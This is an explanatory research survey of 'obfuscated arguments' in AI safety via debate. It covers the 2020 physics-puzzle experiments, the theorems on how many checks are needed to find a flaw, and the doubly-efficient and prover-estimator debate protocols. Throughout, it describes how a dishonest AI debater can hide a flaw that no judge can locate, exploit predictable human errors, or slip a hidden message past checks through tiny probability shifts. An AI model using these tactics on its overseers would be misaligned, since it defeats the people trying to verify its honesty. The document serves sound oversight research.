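The main evidence is a set of argument trees about physics puzzles, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In each tree, the dishonest answers to the lower questions together support the dishonest answer at the top. Barnes and Christiano could find no easier way to locate the flaw than checking every node. At the early forks, they could not tell which half of the tree contained it. They seemed able to build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

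They also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison. Each tree already had about 30 nodes when less than half of it had been expanded. In one, about a set of three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes. They noticed that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular node. To repair that part, the honest debater would have to go back and account for every force on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy of both water and air.

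The largest disagreement between the two sides at any leaf was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was "probably unreasonable".

Such small disagreements matter because these arguments hold only if every step does. If an argument has 30 steps and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the whole argument is only 29% likely to be right. At 1% per step, it is 74% likely to be right. A dishonest debater can cast serious doubt on a sound argument while calling each step only slightly uncertain. To catch this, a lay judge would have to distinguish steps that are 96% likely to be right from steps that are 99% likely.

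The team also used similar arguments in free-text debates, so the tactic did not depend on the structured debate rules. It was less clear how much the tactic helped there, because the dishonest side could already win by being vague or changing the subject.

### Why cross-examination does not help

Cross-examination exposes a debater who gives different answers depending on which step is under attack, but an obfuscated argument does not require such inconsistency. The dishonest debater can define every term at the start, answer each question the same way every time, and still leave the honest debater with 1,024 clear claims, one of which is false.

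Questioning a saved copy of the dishonest debater cannot reveal the flaw, because the copy cannot locate it. The team usually assumes that both debaters are copies of one model, which gives the honest debater all of the opponent's knowledge. This does not help, because that knowledge does not include the flaw's location.

The other rules have the same problem. Recursion payments reward a debater who can steer towards a mistake, but here the honest debater would pay at all ten forks and recover the money about once in a thousand debates. The December rules also let debaters give probabilities and say how one answer depends on another, which helps the honest debater describe the uncertainty accurately but doesn't remove it. Barnes told Filan that this problem, unlike ambiguity, would need "a completely different approach".

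### What debaters with limited computing power can secure

The PSPACE and NEXP results avoid the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could work out every leaf. Barnes and Christiano put the limit for polynomial-time debaters at MA because of obfuscated arguments.

Debaters with limited time can get that far without recursion. They write out their whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human judge checks it for mistakes. Recursion was supposed to allow much more, because checking a single path could be enough to judge an enormous tree of arguments that nobody wrote out. But the path is good evidence only if the opponent would have led the judge to any flaw in the tree. When the opponent is guessing where to look, a correct leaf is weak evidence that the other leaves are correct.

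A judge can therefore trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust, meaning that it fails only if many steps are wrong. For example, the judge might check 20 random leaves of an argument that has 1,024. If the conclusion fails only when at least a quarter of the leaves are false, the checks will catch a false conclusion more than 99% of the time. If one false leaf is enough to overturn it, they have about a 2% chance of finding that leaf. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

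In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues turned this into a theorem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They use a number, ρ, to measure how easily errors in the subclaims overturn a conclusion. If the conclusion needs every subclaim to be true, ρ is the number of subclaims, so it is 2 when each claim rests on two others. For a tree of depth *d*, any procedure needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> checks to find a flaw reliably. When ρ is 2 and the depth is 10, being right at least 90% of the time takes at least 820 checks.

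These checks include both the honest debater's and the judge's. The judge might make only one, but the honest debater would then have to predict the judge's verdict on hundreds of leaves before knowing which one to point out. The result holds even if the honest debater cooperates fully with the judge and both can see the entire tree, so no new rule for choosing branches can avoid this limit.

The theorem assumes that every leaf is a different question. It also treats human judgement as a black box, so the debaters can ask a question and get an answer but can't use anything about how the person reached it. Some of the most powerful results in the theory of proofs depend on opening such a box. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, since it would mean something like reading a person's code. They think the second debater's ability to solve the same problems as the first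 might offer another way around the theorem, but they don't know how to use it. The theorem also doesn't account for any sense a debater might have of where a mistake is likely to be, unless that sense comes from checking leaves.

Work on debate's power has continued, but it has not settled what happens when debaters have realistic limits. In their February 2026 paper on how little a judge needs to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume unlimited debaters. They list as an open problem whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters were limited.

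### Knowing an answer without having an argument for it

Barnes and Christiano thought the fall to MA had caused serious trouble in their human debates, even though no real system could handle all of PSPACE. Their reason was that experts know much more than they can prove to a layperson. There are many questions on which an expert can reasonably be 90% confident, but far fewer on which the expert could, in a reasonable time, write an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson could check at every step.

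Experts think with concepts that compress a great deal of experience. A physicist may trust a line of reasoning because similar ones have worked before. When the argument is restated without those concepts, it becomes much longer and may no longer resemble the physicist's own thinking, so the physicist's skill is less useful for finding mistakes in it. Barnes and Christiano expected the same problem in a model that had learned powerful shortcuts. Every argument a person could follow might be too unwieldy for the model to search for errors, or the model might be able to search some of them reliably but be unable to convince the judge that it could.

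Barnes gave Filan the simple example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Debate could in principle test this by having one side claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data and letting the other side challenge either claim. Thirty such choices would narrow a billion examples to one. But no sensible model records how a rule performed on each example, so neither debater would have the information to choose which half to challenge.

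Barnes and Christiano therefore began looking for something to add to debate. One idea was imitative generalization, which searches for written guidance that people find plausible in advance and that helps them get the right answers on known examples. Barnes gave the example of a classifier that has seen huskies only in snow. It might learn to call any snowy picture a husky, whereas people would prefer guidance that describes the dog, which they could then apply to pictures taken on grass. In 2021 Barnes said that no version of the idea yet looked workable. The main difficulty was finding a form of guidance that people can understand and that is about as easy to optimize as a neural network.

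### The same problem in amplification

Iterated distillation and amplification, usually called IDA or amplification, is a related proposal from Christiano. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. A new model learns to imitate the person and assistants working together, then becomes the assistant for the next round. Repeating this many times should produce a model that answers as a very large team of people would if each handled one small question.

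The process also relies on an unseen tree of questions, and a tree that includes questions the model does not know how to answer is the equivalent of an obfuscated argument. If someone split the RSA-2048 question into a thousand intervals and asked whether each contained a factor, the model would do well on average by answering "no" every time. Almost all of its answers would be right, but together they would lead to the false conclusion that the number is prime. Barnes and Christiano's team pointed out that one cannot always distinguish such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

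Debate at least includes an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false. Basic amplification has no opponent, and the problem can occur without any dishonesty because a person can accidentally break a question down badly. The team only outlined this argument, in reply to a reader, and did not report any experiments on it.

### Replies to the argument

Readers of the December report suggested several solutions. One reader proposed that each debater write a complete argument at the start, in language the judge can understand, and that the opponent then quote any passage that is unsupported or contradictory. The team agreed that this would work and said it was close to how they expected people to run debate in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write out in full, which limits it to problems in MA.

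How much work this takes depends on how much longer the model's argument becomes when it is explained to a person. Suppose a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain. Writing everything out takes a million steps. A recursive debate would need only about 2,000, with 1,000 for the model's own argument and 1,000 to explain the one step in dispute. But if neither debater knows which step is wrong, the honest debater has to examine all 1,000 explanations, which brings the work back to about a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the explanation for people could be as long as a model's entire training data. In the code review example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the programmer would have to document how and why every part of the code works and prepare an answer to every plausible criticism.

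Another reader suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The team called this the obvious next step. It can work only if judges can recognize some feature that obfuscated arguments have and honest ones lack. Barnes and Christiano had considered two candidates. The first is that obfuscated arguments do not reflect how the debater came to believe the answer, but honest debaters also have to replace their intuitions with longer explanations. The second is that obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, but the same is true of many honest arguments.

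An expert may still sense that something is wrong. The team gave the example of an experienced physicist who feels that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. A lay judge cannot check that feeling, and the dishonest debater can claim to have the opposite one. This reply therefore depends on whether experts can turn their suspicions into reasons that a judge can assess, which the team did not test.

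The same reader wondered whether physics was a special case. Barnes thought other subjects might be worse. Barnes told Filan that someone with a little experience in mechanics might find an argument suspicious if it avoids energy and tracks every force. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. This gives a reason to doubt that judges could spot such arguments in unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't show that debaters could build them there.

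The evidence from physics is thin. The same people wrote the dishonest arguments and judged that the flaws were hard to find. When the reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the team said no one had done so systematically and that it would welcome such experiments. Barnes told Filan that the team had "eyeballed" a number of these arguments and had not established the result in a way that other people should necessarily believe, though Barnes was still pessimistic.

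Later papers state the problem more firmly without adding new experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that an opponent facing an obfuscated argument "can do no better than random guessing". Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that training would tend to lead debaters to it, and cite the 2020 experiments as their evidence. The theorem shows how bad the problem is once a debater has such an argument, but the physics trees can only suggest how often a debater can find one for a question whose answer the opponent knows.

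## The view that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice

In a 2025 comment on prover-estimator debate, a new protocol meant to deal with obfuscation, Barnes allowed that the problem might rarely come up, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build for most false claims or because most true claims have a fairly short argument that can survive a few mistakes. Barnes's other remaining hopes depended on better debate rules.

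### How much both debaters must not know

The 2020 recipe needs many subclaims that bear on the question and that both debaters consider about 50% likely. The logic example assumes that these exist. Its tree of depth 10 uses 1,023 of them, and each debate passes through ten.

Debaters' real knowledge may not have enough of the gaps that an obfuscated argument needs. Someone who knows enough physics to be sure that the water won't spill usually also knows a lot about weight, buoyancy and displacement. The honest debater could then already judge many of the subclaims a dishonest debater might pick. Barnes thought it "definitely plausible" that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is structured, but did not name the assumptions. Li and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it doesn't account for any sense a debater has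 of where a mistake is likely to be.

That sense would have to be very good, though. In a tree of depth 10 with one false leaf, the honest debater must choose correctly ten times in a row:

| Chance of choosing the right branch at each fork | Chance of reaching the false leaf |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A physicist with a decent hunch about which subclaim is flawed at each step would do far better than chance but still lose most debates, because the hunch has to be right at every step. For this view to hold, either the honest debater must nearly always know which subclaim is flawed, or the dishonest debater must run out of suitable subclaims after a few levels.

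The physics trees are some evidence against this view, because the OpenAI team seemed able to build one for every puzzle it was studying. Barnes and Christiano also pointed to incorrect proofs that people believed for years. These proofs are weaker evidence than they seem, because an honest debater already knows that the conclusion is false and so has a much better reason to keep searching for the flaw than most readers of a plausible proof have.

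Later experiments also provide little evidence of how common obfuscated arguments are. Irving wrote in 2025 that this follow-up work had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

### Chains and independent supports

If true claims usually have arguments that can survive a single mistake, it matters less whether false claims can have obfuscated arguments. A judge could refuse to trust any long argument that one hidden mistake would overturn. This would take away dishonest debaters' best tactic without hurting honest debaters much, since they could usually offer a sturdier argument.

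An argument that needs all of its 20 steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, is only about 82% likely to hold. A conclusion that follows if most of its evidence is right can be safer, even when each piece of evidence is much weaker than a step in that chain. With five independent pieces, each 80% reliable, most are right about 94% of the time. With nine, most are right 98% of the time.

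Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most of the scientific literature supports a drug. Suppose there are 60 studies, of which 40 found that the drug works. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to bring the count to a tie, and a dishonest debater can't hide that many errors from random checks. They expect arguments to be similarly robust to a few errors in other empirical science and in law, where the truth depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

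"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" also proves that a stable version of an argument exists whenever the claims at its base have enough independent evidence. The proof adapts John von Neumann's method of using majority votes to get reliable results from unreliable parts.

Barnes suggested that the honest debaters of 2020 may have missed such arguments and could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. The rules may have discouraged this, because a debater who lost one disputed claim lost the debate. Debaters had little reason to add a third or fourth supporting claim that was only likely to be true, since it gave the opponent another claim to attack. In the iceberg puzzle, an honest debater could have combined the argument about displaced weight with, for example, the result of melting a hollow ice cube in a full glass. The team never reported going back to its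 puzzles to see whether arguments of this kind would have won.

Irving lists three properties that an honest argument needs. It must be stable, which means roughly that small errors in its subclaims do not change the conclusion. It must also be compact, and the debater making it must know how to answer the claims in it. The last condition excludes some mathematical tricks. For example, one can rewrite a problem algebraically so that a huge number of separate values all carry evidence about the answer. The argument then looks very stable, but a debater who can't work out the values can't use it.

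Independence is hard to judge as well. Suppose all five pieces of evidence rely on one measuring method, and there is a 10% chance that the method is faulty and makes all five wrong. The chance that most of them are right falls from 94% to about 85%, and adding more evidence of the same kind cannot raise it above 90%. A dishonest debater would have an incentive to present one source as three, and the protocol's designers ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

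Some inferences are fragile even when they concern everyday facts. One reader gave the example of whether the largest human is a man. If the only evidence is an estimate of the chance that a random man is larger than a random woman, and that estimate is near 50%, a tiny change in it is enough to reverse the answer. But an honest debater needs only one robust argument, and records of very large people would probably provide it.

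Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an "optimistic hope" that questions divide cleanly into those that need every step to be exact, as in mathematical proofs, and those that rest on noisy evidence. Debaters could then write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for the rest. Physics puzzles do not fit neatly into either group. Their answers are empirical facts, but the OpenAI team's debaters explained them with chains of deductions in ordinary language. These chains were too informal for a proof checker, and a majority vote would not suit them because a single wrong step could undermine the conclusion.

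### How much work debate has to do

Jacob Pfau, then Irving's colleague at the UK AI Security Institute, agreed with Barnes that researchers should find out how often true claims have short, robust arguments. But Pfau expected that debate would need to do less than the 2020 work assumed. Pfau argued that experience with current language models gives a strong reason to expect that they will keep generalising usefully from questions with checkable answers to less clear-cut ones, such as which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. Debate would only have to make those answers more reliable, so its practical value depends mainly on how much the training costs.

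On this view, an occasional obfuscated argument is tolerable. A developer whose model is already mostly honest might accept a procedure that catches most of its remaining errors, much as people use code review even though it misses some bugs.

The weakness of this view is that debate training changes the model. Obfuscation might be rare in the answers a model gives today but become common once training rewards whatever wins debates. It is also hard to confirm that answers are "usable" on questions nobody can check, since Wen and colleagues found that training can make wrong answers more convincing.

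*Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) provides some early evidence on how much compute debate needs. It replaces training with a less compute-intensive procedure that has a model produce several attempts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This improved accuracy on programming, puzzle and formal proof tasks. Improving only the debater who proposes answers, against a fixed critic, worked about as well as improving both. If the same is true of real training, developers may be able to leave the critic untrained, which should reduce the compute required.

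A program can check the answers to all of these tasks, and to the mathematics problems on which Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking. They list "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic checks, as future work and say scalable oversight is most valuable there. Pfau's argument is about those tasks, so for now it rests on people's general experience with models.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

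Obfuscation would also matter less if dishonest debaters were worse at persuading judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They noted that most experiments count defending the wrong answer as lying, although a debater who believes that answer isn't lying.

The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and then answered reworded versions. The researchers treated a consistent answer as a belief and dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

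The models then debated each other in pairs, with each debater taking three turns of about 200 words. In the main comparison, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each model argued both sides of every question. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. The researchers converted the results into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead predicts winning about 64% of the time.

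| Model | Overall Elo rating | Higher when arguing for its own belief? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | Yes |

Carro and colleagues took this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but some of their other results make that less clear. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it usually rated the one that contradicted the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. And when a model was given a description of a judge who disagreed with it, it often chose to defend the judge's side over its own.

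A bigger problem is that the judge, Haiku, may have already shared the debaters' beliefs. It saw each question 24 times in these debates, with different debaters and orders, and on average gave the same verdict 84.5% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that Haiku's prior opinions played a large part. If Haiku shares many of the debaters' moral views, which seems likely for models with similar training, then a debater arguing for its own belief would often be arguing for something Haiku already thought. That could produce much of the advantage even if the debaters argued no better for their own beliefs.

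Even if the effect is real, it has little bearing on obfuscated arguments. The questions have no agreed right answers, so there is no false conclusion to prove. The debates are too short for a large argument tree, and the models weren't trained to win them. In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater also disbelieves only the conclusion. It considers each subclaim about as likely as the honest debater does, so it doesn't have to sound convincing while defending subclaims it disbelieves.

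A follow-up by Carro and colleagues in 2026 used factual questions about little-known technologies, with two possible answers to each. Each side of a debate had three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy did not improve their accuracy. The truth therefore had some advantage in debate, but judges were still far below the 90% that the OpenAI team had wanted. When similar judges discussed a case as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer. Panels of more varied judges showed the opposite pattern.

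### Knowledge that comes from patterns

Barnes thought it "pretty easy" to find counterexamples to the hope that everything debaters know has a compact, stable argument, and cited one from Christiano's *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020). In it, a language model trains on large amounts of English and Klingon text, with no translations between them, and becomes fluent in both. The model probably knows a lot about what Klingon phrases mean, but no human speaks both languages, so nobody can check its translations.

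Suppose one debater says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They can quote sentences that contain the word, but each is weak evidence, and to interpret it they must first agree on what the rest of the sentence means. That may be no easier than the original question. The debaters may also be unable to cite the evidence they learned from, just as a person who speaks Spanish and English can translate a word without remembering all the texts they learned it from.

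This case is a problem for the argument from independent evidence because the evidence is plentiful. Five uses of "qapla" would give a fairly reliable majority if each pointed to the right meaning 80% of the time, but if each did so only 52% of the time, it would take about 1,700 uses to be 95% sure. An argument from that many uses would be sturdy but far from compact, and the debater might not be able to state it, so it fails two of Irving's three conditions.

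One reader suggested that each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary and that the judge decide which is more helpful for a randomly chosen passage. The reply was that repeating this throughout training would probably take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, so someone who relies on a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator.

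Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis in 2020 was that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by learning from data, and that debate is suited to the first. Christiano expected the second kind of knowledge to become more common as models learn by trial and error. A model might then predict that a business plan will make a lot of money, with only its intuition as a reason. Questions of research judgement, the looser kind Pfau had in mind, may also depend on intuition.

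Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might still be relatively rare, but nobody has measured how often they occur. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the question of when debaters can find stable arguments in "messy, unformalized settings" as an open problem, and Pfau has proposed a set of "proof advice" questions to test it. Physicists could also start with the 2020 puzzles and look for stable arguments for the known answers.

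## The view that new debate rules can remove the advantage

Under the 2020 rules, an obfuscated argument wins because the honest debater must point out the flaw but cannot find it. Researchers have since tried two changes. Doubly-efficient debate makes a debater write out the whole argument, so that a patient opponent can always find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate lets a debater who cannot find the flaw estimate how likely each step is to be wrong, and sets the rewards so that these estimates are enough.

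### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate for debaters with limited computing power. It drops recursion and, as in the logic-gate example, has one debater write down every step and the other name one for the judge to check. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs time on the order of *T* log *T*, so the extra work per step grows very slowly. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

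An obfuscated argument fails here because the honest debater can read all of it. Someone who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which nobody could do.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. No company could pay experts to read every draft that training produces. With this protocol, the experts would read only a small, fixed number of sentences from each draft. But the model must be able to write out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time, and recursion was meant for arguments too long to check that way.

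Human judgements also vary from person to person, so one version of the protocol has the debater state a probability for each step. The opponent challenges any probability that is too far off, and the judge settles the challenge by sampling many human judgements. The fixed number of judgements can then be very large. The protocol's formula gives about 20 million for one disputed step, even when errors in the steps have little effect on the result.

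Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, found a gap in this version. A debater can shift every probability in the same direction, by too little to justify a challenge at any step, and still win with the correct answer. Over a long debate, these shifts can add up to a message unrelated to the question, such as a hint about who neglected an unsafe bridge. They propose also checking the average over a run of steps. An average over 100 steps exposes a persistent shift a tenth the size of the smallest one that a check on a single step can detect. This doesn't help much with obfuscated arguments, where the problem is one false step among many true ones, because an average can't show which step is false.

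### Paying for probabilities instead of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate is still recursive. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a programmer who submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be confident that the function has bugs without being able to find one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. The reviewer loses under the old rules, but only has to give reasonable probabilities under the new ones.

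The prover answers the question and argues for the answer. The estimator says how likely each claim is to be true. Either of them may be dishonest. A debate with *d* levels of subclaims goes like this:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns that probability into a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small opening reward if it matches the prover's answer.
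2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A random draw makes each one true or false before the estimator moves to the next, so later probabilities can depend on earlier results.
4. The drawn results imply that the current claim is true or false. The prover gains if, on average, this differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
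5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the last claim is true. The prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator's probability was.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The rewards grow from level to level, so the judge's final decision counts most. Before that decision, the prover has to supply the evidence for the last claim without seeing the rest of the debate. As in cross-examination, this keeps the prover from adjusting the evidence to suit the route the debate took.

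In the old protocol, the opponent chose which subclaim to pursue and lost if it chose a true one. Here the prover chooses, after seeing the estimator's probabilities. The estimator doesn't have to identify a flaw, but its probabilities must be good enough that the prover cannot predict whether they are too high or too low.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither side can identify it. The estimator correctly gives the main claim a probability of 0.

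The estimator then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true overall, but adjusts that chance based on the earlier draws. The first subclaim gets 90%, the second gets 89% if the first came out true, and the tenth gets 0% if the first nine all came out true. If the estimator treated the ten as independent, they would all come out true 35% of the time, which would contradict the 0% it gave the main claim. With the adjustment, the draws always contain exactly one false subclaim, so the prover gains nothing from the consistency check in step 4.

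The prover then picks a subclaim, which is true nine times in ten. When it is true, the estimator's 90% is off by only 0.1. If the judge decided that subclaim, a prover who had said "too low" would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten, for an average gain of zero.

The prover can hide the flaw again by splitting the chosen subclaim into ten more. Each of these has a 1% chance of being false, so the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true and is usually off by 1/100. At a third level it is usually off by 1/1,000, and the average gain is still zero.

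Under the old rules, an opponent who guessed at random would have found the false subclaim in one in ten debates with one level and one in a thousand with three. Under the new rules, the estimator knows no more than that opponent about which subclaim is false, but no longer loses the debate because of it.

### How errors spread through an argument

A dishonest estimator can exploit the same rules. When the prover's claim is true, the estimator can call it false and give many subclaims probabilities that are each only slightly too low. Whether this works depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors, which stability measures.

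Let *z*\* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let *f* be the rule that turns a list of answers into a conclusion. The estimator's probabilities produce a random list *z*. The argument is ρ-stable if, whatever probabilities the estimator gives,

Pr[*f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*z*\*)] ≤ ρ × max<sub>*i*</sub> Pr[*z<sub>i</sub>* ≠ *z<sub>i</sub>*\*]

If no subclaim has more than a 1% chance of coming out wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of coming out wrong. Mathematicians call the smallest such ρ the fractional block sensitivity of *f*. Li and colleagues use the same ρ in their theorem about how many checks it takes to find a flaw.

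In the earlier drug example, 40 of 60 studies support the drug, and the conclusion fails only if at least ten of those 40 are wrong together. An estimator who may give each study at most a 1% chance of being wrong can cast the most doubt on the conclusion by dividing the 40 into four groups of ten and giving each group a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. The conclusion is then wrong 4% of the time. No other arrangement can exceed 4%, because the 40 studies' chances of being wrong add up to at most 40 percentage points, and the conclusion fails only when at least ten studies are wrong. So ρ is 4, and it stays at 4 for a larger set of studies if two thirds of them support the drug.

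A proof with 60 steps, by contrast, fails if any step is wrong. The estimator can give each step a 1% chance of being the only wrong one, so the conclusion fails 60% of the time. Here ρ is 60, and in general an argument that needs all *q* of its subclaims has ρ = *q*.

The protocol guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, on a scale where the judge's final decision can be worth up to 1. The table covers the case where every claim, at every level, rests on 60 subclaims.

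| Levels of subclaims | Leaves in the full tree | Payoff if two thirds of the subclaims support each claim (ρ = 4) | Payoff if each claim needs all its subclaims (ρ = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1/16 | 1/3,600 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1/64 | 1/216,000 |
| 3 | 216,000 | 1/256 | 1/12,960,000 |

The smaller the payoff, the more debates training needs to distinguish an honest prover from a dishonest one. For the stable argument, the payoff shrinks much more slowly than the tree grows, but for the fragile one it is smaller than one over the number of leaves, so the new rules are no better than having an opponent pick branches at random. Li and colleagues' theorem suggests that better-designed rewards would not solve this problem.

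### What the theorem guarantees

The completeness half of the theorem guarantees that an honest prover will average at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover's argument is ρ-stable and the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it.

In the drug example, which has one level of subclaims, lying doesn't help the estimator because the opening reward is worth up to 1/16, while the consistency check is worth up to 1/4 and the judge's decision up to 1.

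| What the estimator does | Opening reward | Consistency check | Judge's decision | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Calls the claim certainly false, then tells the truth about the studies | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Calls the claim certainly false and spreads the doubt over the 40 studies | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the last row, the estimator has to give each of the 40 studies only a 75% chance of being right, because this is the least doubt that makes the conclusion certain to fail. The prover picks one of the studies, the judge confirms it, and the estimator is off by 1/4. The rewards grow by exactly enough to offset the thinner doubt, so the estimator loses the same amount whether it drops the lie early or late. In a deeper debate, the lie may pass through several levels before the estimator is penalized for it.

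Soundness covers dishonest provers. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η

where η can be as small as one likes if the estimator has enough computing power. A prover who is right on 80% of questions can therefore earn only about 80% of what an always-honest prover earns. This half of the theorem doesn't need the prover's arguments to be stable, and it doesn't need either side to know the answers to the subclaims. The protocol would be worthless otherwise, since a dishonest prover would simply choose an unstable argument full of questions that nobody can answer.

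Together, the two halves bound the prover's error rate if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover's strategy assumes that the estimator will find the best reply to it. If at most 1% of questions lack a stable argument, and at most 1% lack one whose subclaims the prover can answer, the prover is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions.

The theorem shows that honest debaters do better on average over many questions. A lucky liar can still do better in a particular debate, so the judge may not be able to tell who is right in that debate. The average result is enough for training, but not for someone who wants to settle one important question.

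The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The bound on its size, leaving out constants, is

*q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup> × *n* × *d*<sup>2</sup> / η<sup>2</sup>

where *n* is the length of the question and each unit of work may include asking the prover's model something. The number of subclaims matters most. The factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, because the estimator has to represent every combination of true and false answers. For 60 subclaims at once, as in the drug example, it has 55 digits. A small η is expensive too. To separate honest from dishonest provers, η has to be smaller than the honest payoff, which multiplies the cost by at least ρ<sup>2(*d*+1)</sup>. With three levels, that is about 66,000 when ρ is 4 and 168 trillion when ρ is 60. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need far less.

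More seriously, the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, and corrects these probabilities whenever the prover could use its own knowledge to tell them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, so the finished estimator is not too large. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. Ordinary training would have to find an equally good estimator without them.

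The estimator must also have access to whatever the prover knows. A reader asked Irving what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could look at the prover's reasoning or the text the prover has seen. He would expect a prover much stronger than the estimator to find arguments that the estimator could not defend against.

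Another reader worried that the prover could exploit predictable human errors. Suppose people tend to reject gloomy claims whether or not they are true. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it can steer the debate to a point where the judge's answers contradict each other. The estimator then loses either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. The problem would affect other forms of debate too, but this protocol gives the prover unusual control over which questions reach the judge.

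### The correction of July 2026

The designers first published their theorem in June 2025, and a version from July 2026 corrects an error in it. The account above follows the corrected version.

Under the original, an honest prover would have received a much larger payoff, about 1/*n* for a question of length *n*, even when the full argument had as many steps as some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 1,000, the payoff would still have been about 1/1,000 with an argument tree of a billion leaves.

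In return, the original required every conclusion to be more certain than the subclaims beneath it. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who assigns each subclaim a 90% probability should assign the main claim, say, 95%. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, because they will rarely all happen together. But an estimator doesn't have to treat them as independent. It can assign a 10% chance to every piece of evidence being wrong at once. Each piece is then 90% likely to be right, and so is the conclusion.

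The original definition of stability limited the error on each subclaim given any results for the earlier ones, which left out errors that coincide. The new definition includes them, so ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims. An estimator's false doubt about a claim is therefore not guaranteed to grow as the debate moves down the tree. It may shrink by a factor of ρ at every level, which is why the payoff now contains ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.

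The correction weakens the protocol's guarantee for long arguments, but the protocol still counters obfuscation, since a dishonest prover gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither side can find. The original theorem excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, while the corrected one allows such arguments and guarantees them a very small payoff.

### True arguments that the new rules reject

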